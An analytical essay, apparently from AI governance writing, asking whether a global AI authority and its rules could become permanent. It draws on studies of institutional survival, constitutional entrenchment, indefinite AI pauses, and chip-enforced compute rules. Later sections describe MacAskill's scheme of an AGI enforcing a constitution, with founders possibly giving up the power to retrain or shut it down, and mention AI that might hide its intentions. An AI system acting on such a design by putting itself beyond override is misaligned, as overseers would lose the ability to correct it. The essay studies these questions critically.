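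Studies of real governments mostly measure regime changes, which a country can survive. *Cliophysics*, an analysis of political stability in Africa, found that the risk of regime change was U-shaped in some countries. It was high when the political order was new, then fell and levelled off, then rose again as the order lost legitimacy. More than 70 per cent of the countries with this pattern had serious to extreme scores on an index of state fragility. Other African countries followed different patterns, so a regime's age alone is a poor guide to when it will fall.

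### How often international organisations die

Many international organisations have died, as researchers found when they counted them. Political scientists had previously assumed that such organisations survive. In *Why do International Organisations Never Die?*, Susan Strange attributed their survival to self-perpetuating secretariats that have a symbiotic relationship with member governments.

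In the largest count, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 of 561 international organisations created between 1815 and 2005, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015 (reported in Debre and Dijkstra, 2020, *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*). She included bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them died within 20 years.

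Death here covers several different events. Members formally dissolved 58 of the organisations, 48 lapsed through inactivity, and four ended when their founding treaties expired. Successors replaced another 61, and 40 merged with or joined another body. These categories account for 211 of the 218 deaths. Only about a fifth of all the organisations in the count, including those that survived, therefore ended without handing their work to another body.

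A high death rate among institutions is less reassuring when successors take their place, as the United Nations did after the League of Nations. If a global AI authority were replaced by a successor with the same inspectors and wider powers, it would count as a death in these figures, but a government that had hoped to escape inspection would be no better off.

International organisations tend to die in waves. A quarter of those in existence died in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. The share rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, which combines statistics with historical case studies, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies outside shocks as a leading factor. If she is right, an authority's survival through quiet decades alone would be little evidence of its durability.

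In her analysis, regional European bodies were about seven times as likely to die over the two centuries as bodies with global membership. Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to die than economic ones, and security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, are among the long survivors. Both are very useful but have little influence on who holds power in the world.

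An AI inspectorate would share features with both durable and fragile institutions. It would probably seek members on every continent and employ technical specialists, and both features are associated with longer survival. But its work would be closer to arms control than to postal service, and states might see its rulings as a threat to their security or wealth.

The European Commission of the Danube is a better comparison for a strong authority than the Postal Union. Governments created it in 1856 to keep the lower river open to shipping. It had its own ships, police and courts, collected dues from passing vessels, borrowed on private markets, and issued binding rules without each member state's approval. The commission survived the First World War, although the victors expelled Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey. It ended in 1939, after Western control of the waterway had weakened. Independent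 revenue and a police force helped it through several crises, but it still depended on the states that dominated the river.

### Organisations that survive and do very little

An organisation can continue to exist while doing little or nothing. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) sorted international economic organisations active since 1950 by what they did. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its stated goals. A zombie keeps its offices open and holds fairly regular meetings but achieves much less than its mandate calls for. A dead organisation may still have a formal secretariat, but it never meets and shows no visible activity. About 52 per cent of the organisations were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and around 10 per cent were dead.

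Gray treats outright death as rare, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found it in more than a third of cases. Both can be right, because they studied different organisations and counted deaths differently. Gray looked only at economic organisations in a later period and put barely functioning bodies in a separate category. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted a body as dead if another had replaced it, and as alive if it had shown any activity in the past ten years.

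Some organisations move back and forth between these conditions. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African states, became inactive a few months after its founding in 1988. It resumed meeting, then stopped in 1994 when Libya refused its turn in the presidency. A summit planned for 2001 collapsed because Morocco's foreign minister didn't attend. The members met in full in 2012, for the first time in eighteen years, although an observer in 2005 might have thought the union was defunct.

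Other institutions survive by taking up new work. West African governments set up the Economic Community of West African States in 1975 to integrate their economies. It achieved little on trade, but in 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and it later built what many people regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. This is the best evidence for Hanson's claim about values, because the organisation lasted by changing its purpose. It also gives a reason to doubt that a useless authority will disappear, since staff who run out of work under one mandate may look for another.

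Gray attributes the differences mainly to the quality of the staff and the secretariat's freedom to make policy. An organisation that cannot meet its ambitions may lose its funding, as members stop paying their dues and send fewer and less senior delegates to meetings. In a later policy brief, Gray replaced her three categories with four (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) and judged each body's meetings and activities against its own past. Anyone monitoring an AI authority could usefully do the same, since a fall in activity would show up years before a formal closure.

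### Which designs last

Debre and Dijkstra asked whether an organisation's design affects its chances of survival. They chose a sample of 150 from a list of 534 to represent different regions and policy fields, and added some prominent bodies such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. By 2014, 89 of the 150 still existed, 36 had ceased to exist, 16 had been replaced and 9 had become part of other organisations.

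Debre and Dijkstra expected flexible treaties to help organisations survive, because clauses that permit withdrawal or amendment should allow an organisation to adapt in a crisis. They found no overall effect, though majority voting was a partial exception. Organisations that used it faced a high risk of death in their first years, but after about a decade they did better than those that needed consensus.

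The size of the secretariat did predict survival. In the main estimate for the years after 1945, organisations with more than 50 staff had about a tenth of the risk of death of smaller ones, and in the estimate going back to 1815 they had about a quarter. Only four large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council COMECON and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. The first three ended after, respectively, the Second World War, Germany's rearmament between the wars and the end of the Cold War. *The Death of Major International Organizations* likewise finds that major bodies die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and identifies 21 major bodies that have died since 1815.

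A large staff can help an organisation survive. Officials may broker compromises, find new tasks or play member states off against one another. Governments may also be reluctant to abandon an organisation that took decades to build, as NATO's members were when the Cold War ended. But powerful states may give large staffs to the organisations they already intend to keep. Debre and Dijkstra leave open whether a large staff itself helps an organisation survive.

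Their data may also exaggerate the effect. They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. They counted an organisation as small if they found no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy in the literature. An organisation that failed long ago and left few records could therefore be counted as small partly because it had failed.

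Debre and Dijkstra also disagree with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni about outside shocks. In their estimates, armed conflict between an organisation's members had no significant effect on its survival. But most of those estimates begin in 1945, so they leave out the decades when organisations' deaths were most common. The two findings are compatible if great wars end small organisations but large ones usually survive, which is how Debre and Dijkstra read the evidence.

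These results suggest that a withdrawal clause will probably not shorten an AI authority's life and that a large secretariat may lengthen it. Drafters who want the authority to be easy to close should consider the size of its staff at least as carefully as its amendment procedure.

### Agencies with a government above them

National agencies are a different kind of test, because a legislature or a minister can abolish them. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, examined the common opinion that American agencies hardly ever disappear by comparing those that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of the 421 agencies in his study, only 27 had disappeared. These were 6 per cent of the total, but about 15 per cent of the agencies that existed in 1923. The second figure is the better measure because the newer agencies had had less time to disappear.

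Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, showed that Kaufman's method overstates agencies' survival because his two snapshots miss any agency created and closed between them. If a government founded ten agencies in 1930 and closed six of them by 1960, the snapshots would include the four survivors and miss all six closures. Kaufman also looked only at agencies within executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

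Lewis instead followed 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of that period. He gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Political turnover was one of the main causes, since an agency was more likely to be closed when its opponents gained power. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with its staff and most of its functions. They also wanted to close the Departments of Commerce, Education and Energy, but failed.

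A closed agency's functions often continue elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and created the Surface Transportation Board to do its remaining work. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, location and function had all changed, even if its staff and some of its tasks survived, but not if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency.

Whether an agency closes seems to depend less on poor performance than one might hope. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies in these countries close because someone above them has the power to close them, and because elections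 keep changing who holds that power. Member states hold it over an international authority, but nobody would hold it over a singleton, so the high closure rate among American agencies is no reason to expect that a singleton would fall.

### When members leave or stop paying

In January 2026 the United States began withdrawing from a number of international organisations. The withdrawals will test how much such bodies depend on one powerful member, but it is too early to know the result. Researchers usually count an organisation that lapses without formally dissolving as dead only after ten years of inactivity, so if the American departure causes one to lapse, its death may not appear in the statistics until the late 2030s.

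*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* covers withdrawals between 1815 and 2014. The departure of a single member often had no effect on how long an organisation lasted, but the departure of several raised the risk that it would end. When a region's dominant power left, the remaining members sometimes made reforms that strengthened the organisation. Some countries that had left later rejoined.

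The United States has also stopped paying for organisations that then survived. It ended its contributions to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 2011, and the agency's officials led the response to the budget crisis. In 2018 it announced that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, whose staff lobbied other governments for larger pledges and kept the agency running. Both agencies had a large staff with good reasons to defend them, and other governments willing to pay.

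When the United States leaves an organisation and the organisation continues, that is evidence that it can survive, but also evidence against its having unchallengeable power, because it failed to hold a member. Losing a member may do more damage to an AI authority than to most organisations. A cultural agency can still list heritage sites after a rich country leaves, but an authority that limits the training of AI systems would lose much of its purpose if the country with the most advanced laboratories left, even if its budget and staff stayed the same.

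Many of the bodies that lasted longest had little power over their members, who could ignore them, underfund them or leave. Their survival shows that weak organisations often last, but there is a large gap in the historical evidence on whether a strong one could keep its power.

### Does the record apply?

People who fear permanence can reply that every organisation in these studies had rivals or was controlled by others, and depended on human staff. Members dissolved them, stopped paying, or founded competitors, and wars destroyed the alliances behind them. A world authority that ran its own AI systems and had no armed rival could not end in any of these ways. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar point about the four sources of past instability. On this view, the lifespans of treaty organisations are poor evidence of how long such an authority would last.

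Skeptics can accept all of that and still ask for evidence that an exception would last, because if the record doesn't apply, it supports neither permanence nor decay. Removing the known causes of collapse may also expose others. The simulated empires that had outgrown the threat of invasion still collapsed, and an authority that had shut down every rival might run into problems that rivals used to reveal.

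The exception would probably also have to begin as an ordinary institution. Governments would negotiate a treaty, fund a secretariat and argue about inspections long before the authority could defend itself against those governments. The record does apply to those early years, when new organisations are most likely to fail. A defender of the permanence argument can answer that AI might shorten this stage, or that the founding powers might arm the authority from the first day. Both are possible, but arming it from the first day requires governments to give up their means of control before they have seen how it behaves.

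How much weight the record deserves also depends on how long the authority is supposed to last. Debre and Dijkstra put the median life of the organisations in their sample at about 65 years, which would mean a yearly risk of failure of roughly 1.1 per cent if that risk were constant. For an even chance of lasting a million years, an authority would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million, some 15,000 times lower. The real risk falls as organisations get older, which narrows the gap, but it seems to level off after about forty years, and any risk that levels off above zero will eventually end an institution.

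No historian could confirm a yearly risk as low as one in 1.4 million by watching institutions. Suppose a thousand AI authorities each ran for a century and none failed. By the usual statistical rule, we could be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk was below about one in 33,000. At that upper limit, an authority would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. No possible track record would be long enough to support claims about millions of years, so skeptics can't reasonably demand one. The evidence would have to come from how the systems work, for example from tests of whether an AI system keeps its goals through years of learning and repeated copying.

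A global AI authority would not need special technology to last fifty years, since about half of ordinary international organisations last at least that long. But no one has tested whether an authority could spend those fifty years enforcing its decisions against major powers that wanted to leave.

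## Whether an authority's rules can be made unchangeable

An authority that lasts for fifty years might keep its founding rules the whole time or drop them in the first decade. Drafters have several legal ways to make a rule hard to change, and AI might give them stronger ones. Any of these can fail, either because people openly change the rule's wording or because they keep the wording but quietly change what they do.

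### A fixed text and a fixed practice

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) distinguishes the "big C" Constitution, which is the formal document, from the "little c" constitution, which includes electoral laws, court rulings and settled habits of government. In the United States, Supreme Court judges have filled in the details of a vague eighteenth-century text, although the text does not explicitly give them the power to review laws. In Britain, political practices can become constitutional without anyone writing them into law.

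A constitution's text can also change while the way a country is governed stays much the same. Politicians in the Dominican Republic have written 29 constitutions since 1844, more than in any other country, but according to the paper, the regime remained authoritarian.

A global authority's conduct could change while its rules stayed the same, or the reverse. Its inspectors might stop enforcing a ban that was still in the treaty, or its members might rewrite the treaty every few years and leave the same officials making the same decisions.

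### Supermajorities and vetoes

The most common way to entrench a rule is to require more than a simple majority to change it. *An institutional approach to constitutional rigidity* gives a worked example of how this protects rules, which is easy to adapt to an AI authority. Suppose the authority's council has seven member states, and each prefers a different limit on AI training, from 1 (the loosest) to 7 (the strictest). Each state votes for any change that moves the limit towards its preference.

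If a change needs five votes, a limit of 3 stays in place because only four states want a stricter one and only two want a looser one. Limits of 4 and 5 stay in place for the same reason. At 2, however, five states want a stricter limit and can get it. If the treaty requires six votes, limits of 2 and 6 also become safe, and if it requires all seven, no limit can change. Entrenchment protects whatever rule is in place when it takes effect, even a bad one, so under either requirement a limit of 2 would survive although five of the seven states thought it too loose.

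A veto gives this blocking power to particular members. The UN Charter combines a veto with a supermajority. The United Nations' *Chapter XVIII* sets out the rule in Article 108. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members, and two thirds of the member states must then ratify it at home, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). An amendment would therefore fail if France alone refused to ratify it, even if the other 192 member states had done so.

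Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can call one, so no permanent member can block the meeting. But all five permanent members must still ratify any change the conference recommends. The founders also required the Assembly to consider calling a conference at its tenth annual session if none had met by then. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could approve that proposal. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold a conference at an appropriate time, but it has never held one.

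The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists three rounds of amendments to the Charter. Amendments that came into force in 1965 enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15, raised the votes it needs for a decision from seven to nine, and enlarged the Economic and Social Council from 18 members to 27. An amendment of 1968 adjusted the voting rule for calling a review conference to match the larger Security Council. The last, in 1973, doubled the Economic and Social Council to 54 members. Each round took between 20 months and two and a half years from the Assembly's vote to entry into force, so the procedure is not especially slow when the permanent members agree, but none of the amendments removed their veto.

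The veto has changed in practice, though. Article 27 says that decisions on anything other than procedure need "the concurring votes" of the permanent members. Read literally, this means that a permanent member's abstention should block a decision. But since the Council's early years, its members have treated resolutions passed with such abstentions as valid. South Africa objected when the International Court of Justice considered its presence in Namibia, arguing that the resolution asking for the court's opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The court rejected the argument in 1971 because the Council's members had consistently accepted the practice for many years. When governments amended Article 27 in the 1960s to raise the number of votes required, they kept the phrase about concurring votes. Article 23 likewise still names the Soviet Union as a permanent member,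 although Russia now has the seat.

This is good evidence that practice can change even when the text is heavily protected. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can get around a veto, because the new reading suited the permanent members. It allowed them to let a resolution pass without endorsing it, and they kept the power to vote no. A reading that took that power away would have met much more resistance.

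### A treaty without an end date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. It came into force in 1970 and required a conference 25 years later to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the members could make that decision for all of them. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a formal vote.

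Any member may still withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing state judges this for itself but must give its reasons to the other members and the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

The 1995 decision removed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's end date, which makes the treaty more likely to survive, but it did not bind any state forever. An amendment needs a majority of all the members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member on the IAEA's board, and no amendment has ever passed. A country that dislikes the rules therefore has a better chance of leaving than of changing them. An AI treaty on this model could have a nearly fixed text and no end date, but a government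 willing to accept the consequences could still leave.

### Clauses that forbid amendment

Some constitutions go further and put certain subjects beyond amendment. In *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, Yaniv Roznai (2017) found such clauses in 17 per cent of the constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27 per cent of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53 per cent of those from 1989 to 2013. Judges in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil can strike down an amendment that violates a protected principle, even if legislators followed the amendment procedure.

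Roznai argues that an amendment to a constitution can be unconstitutional because the power to amend is delegated. If that power were supreme, nothing should limit it, and a later decision should normally override an earlier one of the same rank. But the people who create a constitution have what he calls primary constituent power, which earlier constitutional rules do not bind. They delegate a lesser power to the legislature or other body that makes amendments, and they can attach limits to it. He thinks some limits apply even if nobody wrote them down, because a body that gets its authority from a constitution cannot use that authority to destroy the constitution's foundations.

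Most of these clauses protect certain principles but not themselves, and Roznai (2014) notes that in practice people can amend the clauses. Legislators can first repeal the clause that forbids a change and then make the change. Portugal's 1976 constitution listed collective ownership of the main means of production among its unamendable principles, and in 1989 parliament removed it from the list. A drafter can close this gap by making the clause forbid its own repeal as well.

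Even that would bind only people who accept the constitution. As Roznai recounts, the French National Assembly decided that the Constitution of 1791 would be unamendable for ten years. The monarchy that constitution provided for fell in August 1792. Roznai's theory allows for this, since primary constituent power can replace an entire legal order and the limits on amendment apply only within that order.

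In an international authority, the member states would hold something like the primary power. If they all agreed to end or replace their treaty, general treaty law would let them do so, even if the treaty banned amendment. Such a ban is a serious obstacle only when some members want to keep the old rule and the others are unwilling to break with them.

### How rigid constitutions end

Elkins and his colleagues studied how long constitutions last, using a census of 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. By 2006 governments had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. They estimate that half of constitutions have ended by age 18 and that only 19 per cent remain at 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years, the age at which Thomas Jefferson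 thought every constitution should expire.

National constitutions last an average of about 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The overall average has fallen over time, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years afterwards.

Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted much longer. In the paper's statistical model, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. The explanation is that a president who wants more power than the constitution allows can give up, amend it or get rid of it, and getting rid of it becomes more attractive if amendment is too difficult.

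Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, but in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get the amendments they wanted through their legislatures, so they oversaw the replacement of their countries' constitutions, in 1993 and 1999, with ones that extended the presidential term. Later presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia persuaded legislators to amend the limits on re-election, and those constitutions survived.

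But the old limit on the president's time in office was gone in all six cases. The figures measure how long whole constitutions last, which is only a rough guide to how long an individual rule lasts. A flexible constitution may last because people can remove the rules they dislike, and a new constitution may keep many of the old rules. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, Elkins and his colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor, compared with 0.98 between the versions before and after a year of amendments.

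Some rules do last. Mexico's constitution of 1917 allows a president only one term, and no president has successfully broken that limit. Elkins and his colleagues attribute this to the constitution's great legitimacy. In their theory, a written rule works by telling people what counts as a violation, so each person can expect others to help resist one.

Norway is a counterexample to the finding that flexible constitutions last longer. Its constitution turned 200 in 2014, although a study by Ginsburg and Melton called it "exceedingly hard to change", according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had lasted even 100 years. Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published the study. Scholars also disagree about whether formal amendment rules predict how often countries amend their constitutions. Among international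 organisations, Debre and Dijkstra found no overall link between flexible treaties and survival. The evidence that rigidity shortens an institution's life is therefore suggestive for states and weak for an AI authority. Such an authority would have no president trying to stay in office, but it might have a powerful member trying to escape a limit.

### Temporary bans that outlast their purpose

A rule can also become hard to remove without any special protection, if everyone with the power to lift it keeps finding reasons not to. Matthew Barnett makes this point in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* by dividing past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. His examples of lifted moratoria include the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research (which combines genes from different organisms) and the 2014 moratorium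 on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. His examples of lasting bans include restrictions on human cloning and the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which states wrote into law in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

Barnett also cites Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and later phased out nuclear power. A ban may even arise without anyone declaring one. Building nuclear plants is legal in the United States, but he notes that nuclear capacity there has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

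His summary simplifies some of these histories. The nuclear test moratorium broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed, and governments agreed on a treaty only after another round of large explosions. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Germany had already legislated to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and its government had only recently extended the plants' lives when the Fukushima accident happened, so the moratorium helped to restore an older policy. Barnett's examples show that a temporary ban can become permanent, but not how often this happens, because he did not draw them from a complete list of moratoria.

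He gives more specific reasons for expecting it with AI. Recombinant DNA researchers could agree on containment measures and go back to work. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions, so a law that demanded proof might never let anyone resume. Computing power would also keep accumulating during a pause, so a longer pause would lead to a bigger sudden jump in AI capability when it ended, and governments would be more nervous about ending it. People who feared for their jobs might defend the ban for reasons unrelated to its original purpose.

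In 2023 Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. The estimate covers legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world that left developers alone, and that have no fixed, predictable expiry date. He defines advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent human thought. A ban that legislators repealed after fifteen years could meet both conditions, so the estimate is not the probability that restrictions will last forever, or that a world government or the police state he warns about will enforce them. He discusses a truly permanent pause separately and does not find it particularly plausible.

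In the discussion below his essay, Barnett says he would be fine with locking in good regulations that prevented dangerous AI, if people knew how to write them.

### A constitution that AGI enforces

All the rules described so far depend on people to enforce them. Elkins and his colleagues point out that a constitution, unlike an ordinary contract, has no outside guarantor. If a president ignores it, judges cannot physically stop him, and each citizen may wait for someone else to resist first. AGI might serve as the outside guarantor that constitutions lack.

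In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. The power might be one country, a company, an alliance or a world government, and the constitution might be very complex.

It would begin by aligning an AGI with the constitution, so that the system had the goal of enforcing it and understood its clauses well enough to apply them to real disputes.

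The dominant power would then give the AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot could be built to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. These robots would also watch for anyone trying to build armed AI systems that were not loyal to the constitution, which would prevent the simplest way around it.

Finnveden and his co-authors also suggest that the dominant power would store copies of the AGI's neural weights in many places. These weights are the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves.

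The last step is meant to catch drift in the systems that do the daily work. The dominant power, or whatever was governing by then, would reload the original AGI from time to time and have it check whether its successors still held to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. Forethought's shorter version, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

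Ordinary entrenchment fixes a rule's text but lets practice depart from it. The Security Council's members, for example, could change the meaning of an abstention because they applied the rule themselves. MacAskill's scheme prevents this by requiring practice to satisfy an interpreter that took no part in the intervening politics.

MacAskill does not think making rules unchangeable requires a world government. A single country could do it within its own borders, and if that country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power, its constitution could last indefinitely. Two countries could also make a treaty that AGI enforced. They would have to verify that all the military and police AI systems on both sides were aligned with the treaty, which would require researchers to understand an AGI's weights far better than they do now. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle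 and that some such treaties would be attractive, because they could spare both sides a war. Some could also be temporary, since an AGI's makers could give it the goal of enforcing a treaty for twenty years and then stopping.

### Rules built into chips

A more limited proposal would build the enforcement into hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof case containing an AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read the data and instructions passing in and out. It could certify, for example, that a company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model or the exact amount.

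It could also enforce rules. The chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the developer included particular safety features, or not take part in a very large training run until several states had approved it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and its makers could also have it destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers think some version is technically feasible but say early ones may have to compromise on security.

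*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls for rules that are easy to update, so that outdated ones don't pile up. A chip's owner or a group of states might control its rules. To stop owners from declining new rules, the guarantee processor could require a software update every three months or so and shut the chip down if none arrived. The paper suggests requiring *k* out of *n* parties to approve each update, so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while an adjustment within an agreed range might need fewer votes.

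Requiring several states to approve updates makes harsh rules harder to impose, but also harder to remove. If an update needs *k* approvals out of *n*, any *n* − *k* + 1 states can block it. With five states and a threshold of four, any two can block a new restriction or the removal of an old one. If each of the five states independently had a 70 per cent chance of approving a change, it would pass about 84 per cent of the time with a threshold of three, 53 per cent with a threshold of four, and 17 per cent if all five had to agree. In reality states would bargain and vote in blocs, but a higher threshold would still make the rules already in the chips harder to change.

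If chips stop working without fresh updates, a state that could block those updates might be able to shut down everyone's computing by doing nothing. Disagreement would end permission to use the chips and leave the restriction in force, whereas the restriction in an ordinary law with an expiry date lapses if legislators fail to agree. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses possible remedies, including longer lifetimes for existing updates when the parties disagree and a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a bill of rights.

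It also discusses ratchets and rules about future rules, which matter most for policy fixity because an update can change how the chips accept later updates. The weakness Roznai found in unamendable clauses could therefore reappear in software. If changing a protected rule requires unanimous consent, but four states can change that requirement, those four can lower it and then remove the rule. The same power could make a rule permanent. Four states that happened to agree one year could raise the threshold to five, and a change of government in three of them would not be enough to lower it again.

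Rules enforced by chips are easier to escape than MacAskill's armed AGI would be, because they apply only to devices that contain the guarantee processor. They would stay in force only if the same states also controlled the factories that made the next generation of chips.

### Interpretation, new cases and changes of mind

Enforcement by AGI or hardware would not remove the need to decide what a rule means. In 1791 Madison disagreed with Hamilton's view that the Constitution allowed Congress to charter a national bank. But in 1816, as president, Madison signed a bill creating one, having accepted that years of practice had settled the question. Anyone storing a copy of Madison's mind to interpret the Constitution would therefore need to choose between his earlier and later views.

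A single AGI might avoid open disagreement by always giving one answer. But the authority's founders would then have to settle their disputes before training it, or let it settle them in ways that some founders never accepted. Suppose one government understands a treaty to ban all AI systems that could take control from humans, and another understands it to ban only those likely to try. Diplomats today can finish a negotiation by leaving the wording vague, but these governments would fight over the training data, because each would want its own interpretation taught to the AGI.

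Unforeseen cases are a harder problem. In Germany's constitution of 1871, 11 of the 78 articles covered railways and telegraphs. A treaty that capped the computation used in AI training could become just as outdated. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every nine months, the rate Barnett cites for computer vision, then after nine years developers could stay under the cap and reach a level of ability that once took about 4,000 times the capped amount. Even if the wording never changed and the cap were enforced on every chip, it would no longer prevent what it was meant to prevent.

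An AGI could solve this by enforcing the purpose of the cap and lowering the number as algorithms improved. The authority's goal would be fixed while its rules changed, perhaps every year, and the people living under it would have to trust the AGI's judgement about what the goal required. The stored original also has limits as a check. If it knows nothing about the intervening century, it may not understand the case it is given, but if its keepers first teach it what has happened, its goals may shift in the same way as those of the successors it is supposed to check. The original's main advantage is that its keepers can restart it as often as they like and compare its answers after different briefings. Like voting among copies, though, this might miss an error that all the answers share.

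Whether the rules can be made permanent also depends on who can overrule the system. If the founders keep a way to retrain it or switch it off, the constitution lasts only as long as they want to keep it, and a later leader in Vargas's position could use the override. Similarly, if a group of states can update the rules on chips, those rules last only until enough of the key-holders want something else. If the founders give up the override, no later leader can use it, but neither can anyone correct a mistake in the original alignment. The more effectively the scheme prevents policy changes, the more certain its makers would have to be that they had got the policy right the first time.

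MacAskill suggests that a rule might also last if its keepers were prevented from changing their minds. People may one day be able to alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could then choose to be unshakeably certain of a religion and to want to stay certain. Rulers might also design their AI successors, and perhaps their children, to share their values, so that no successor would want to use the override. The founders would still have to be willing to do this to themselves and their heirs, and the first generation would have to go through with it while still free to refuse.

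## Whether an authority's power can escape every outside check

A government with an army, its own computers and willing trading partners can ignore a treaty even if nobody can amend it. So whether a global authority's power could become unchallengeable depends on what outsiders could still do to it, not on how harshly it behaves. Even an authority that hardly ever gives orders might leave nobody able to refuse them.

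### The kindly master

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) defines domination as a power to interfere in someone's choices without that person's permission or control. Interference can mean removing an option, penalizing it, or deceiving or manipulating the person choosing. Whoever holds this power dominates that person even if they never use it.

In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit tells Mounk that the idea goes back to the Romans, who imagined a slave with a gentle and gullible master. The slave does almost whatever he likes, but only because his master lets him, so he isn't free. American colonists made a similar complaint in the 1760s. When the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, it declared that it still had the right to tax them. Joseph Priestley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's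 *Republicanism*, observed that the same power that could make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last.

Suppose a global authority controls the only advanced AI systems, uses them to cure diseases and settle disputes fairly, and threatens nobody. Pettit's account of domination covers this case, because a benevolent despot may protect people from one another, but nothing forces the despot to keep doing so.

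Critics since William Paley in 1785 have replied that this is just another way of describing security. They think that if an authority is almost certain to stay benevolent, its subjects have nothing more to want. Pettit answers that a kind master and a law that limits the master can both make interference unlikely, but only the law reduces the master's power. The critics have a point if the aim is to forecast harm, because the reason harm is unlikely doesn't change how likely it is. But whether an arrangement is irreversible depends on what people could do if the forecast were wrong.

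Pettit doesn't object to power when the people subject to it control it. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms. An inspectorate is in Bob's position if the members it inspects wrote the inspection rules and can rewrite them. Pettit seems to think most existing bodies are like this. E-International Relations quotes him as writing that states and peoples "can control international agencies quite effectively", though he was writing about agencies without armies or AI systems of their own.

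Domination is also a relation between particular parties, so an authority might dominate Malta but not China. It might dominate most of humanity while three or four large states could still stop it. Its power becomes unchallengeable only when no one can stop it.

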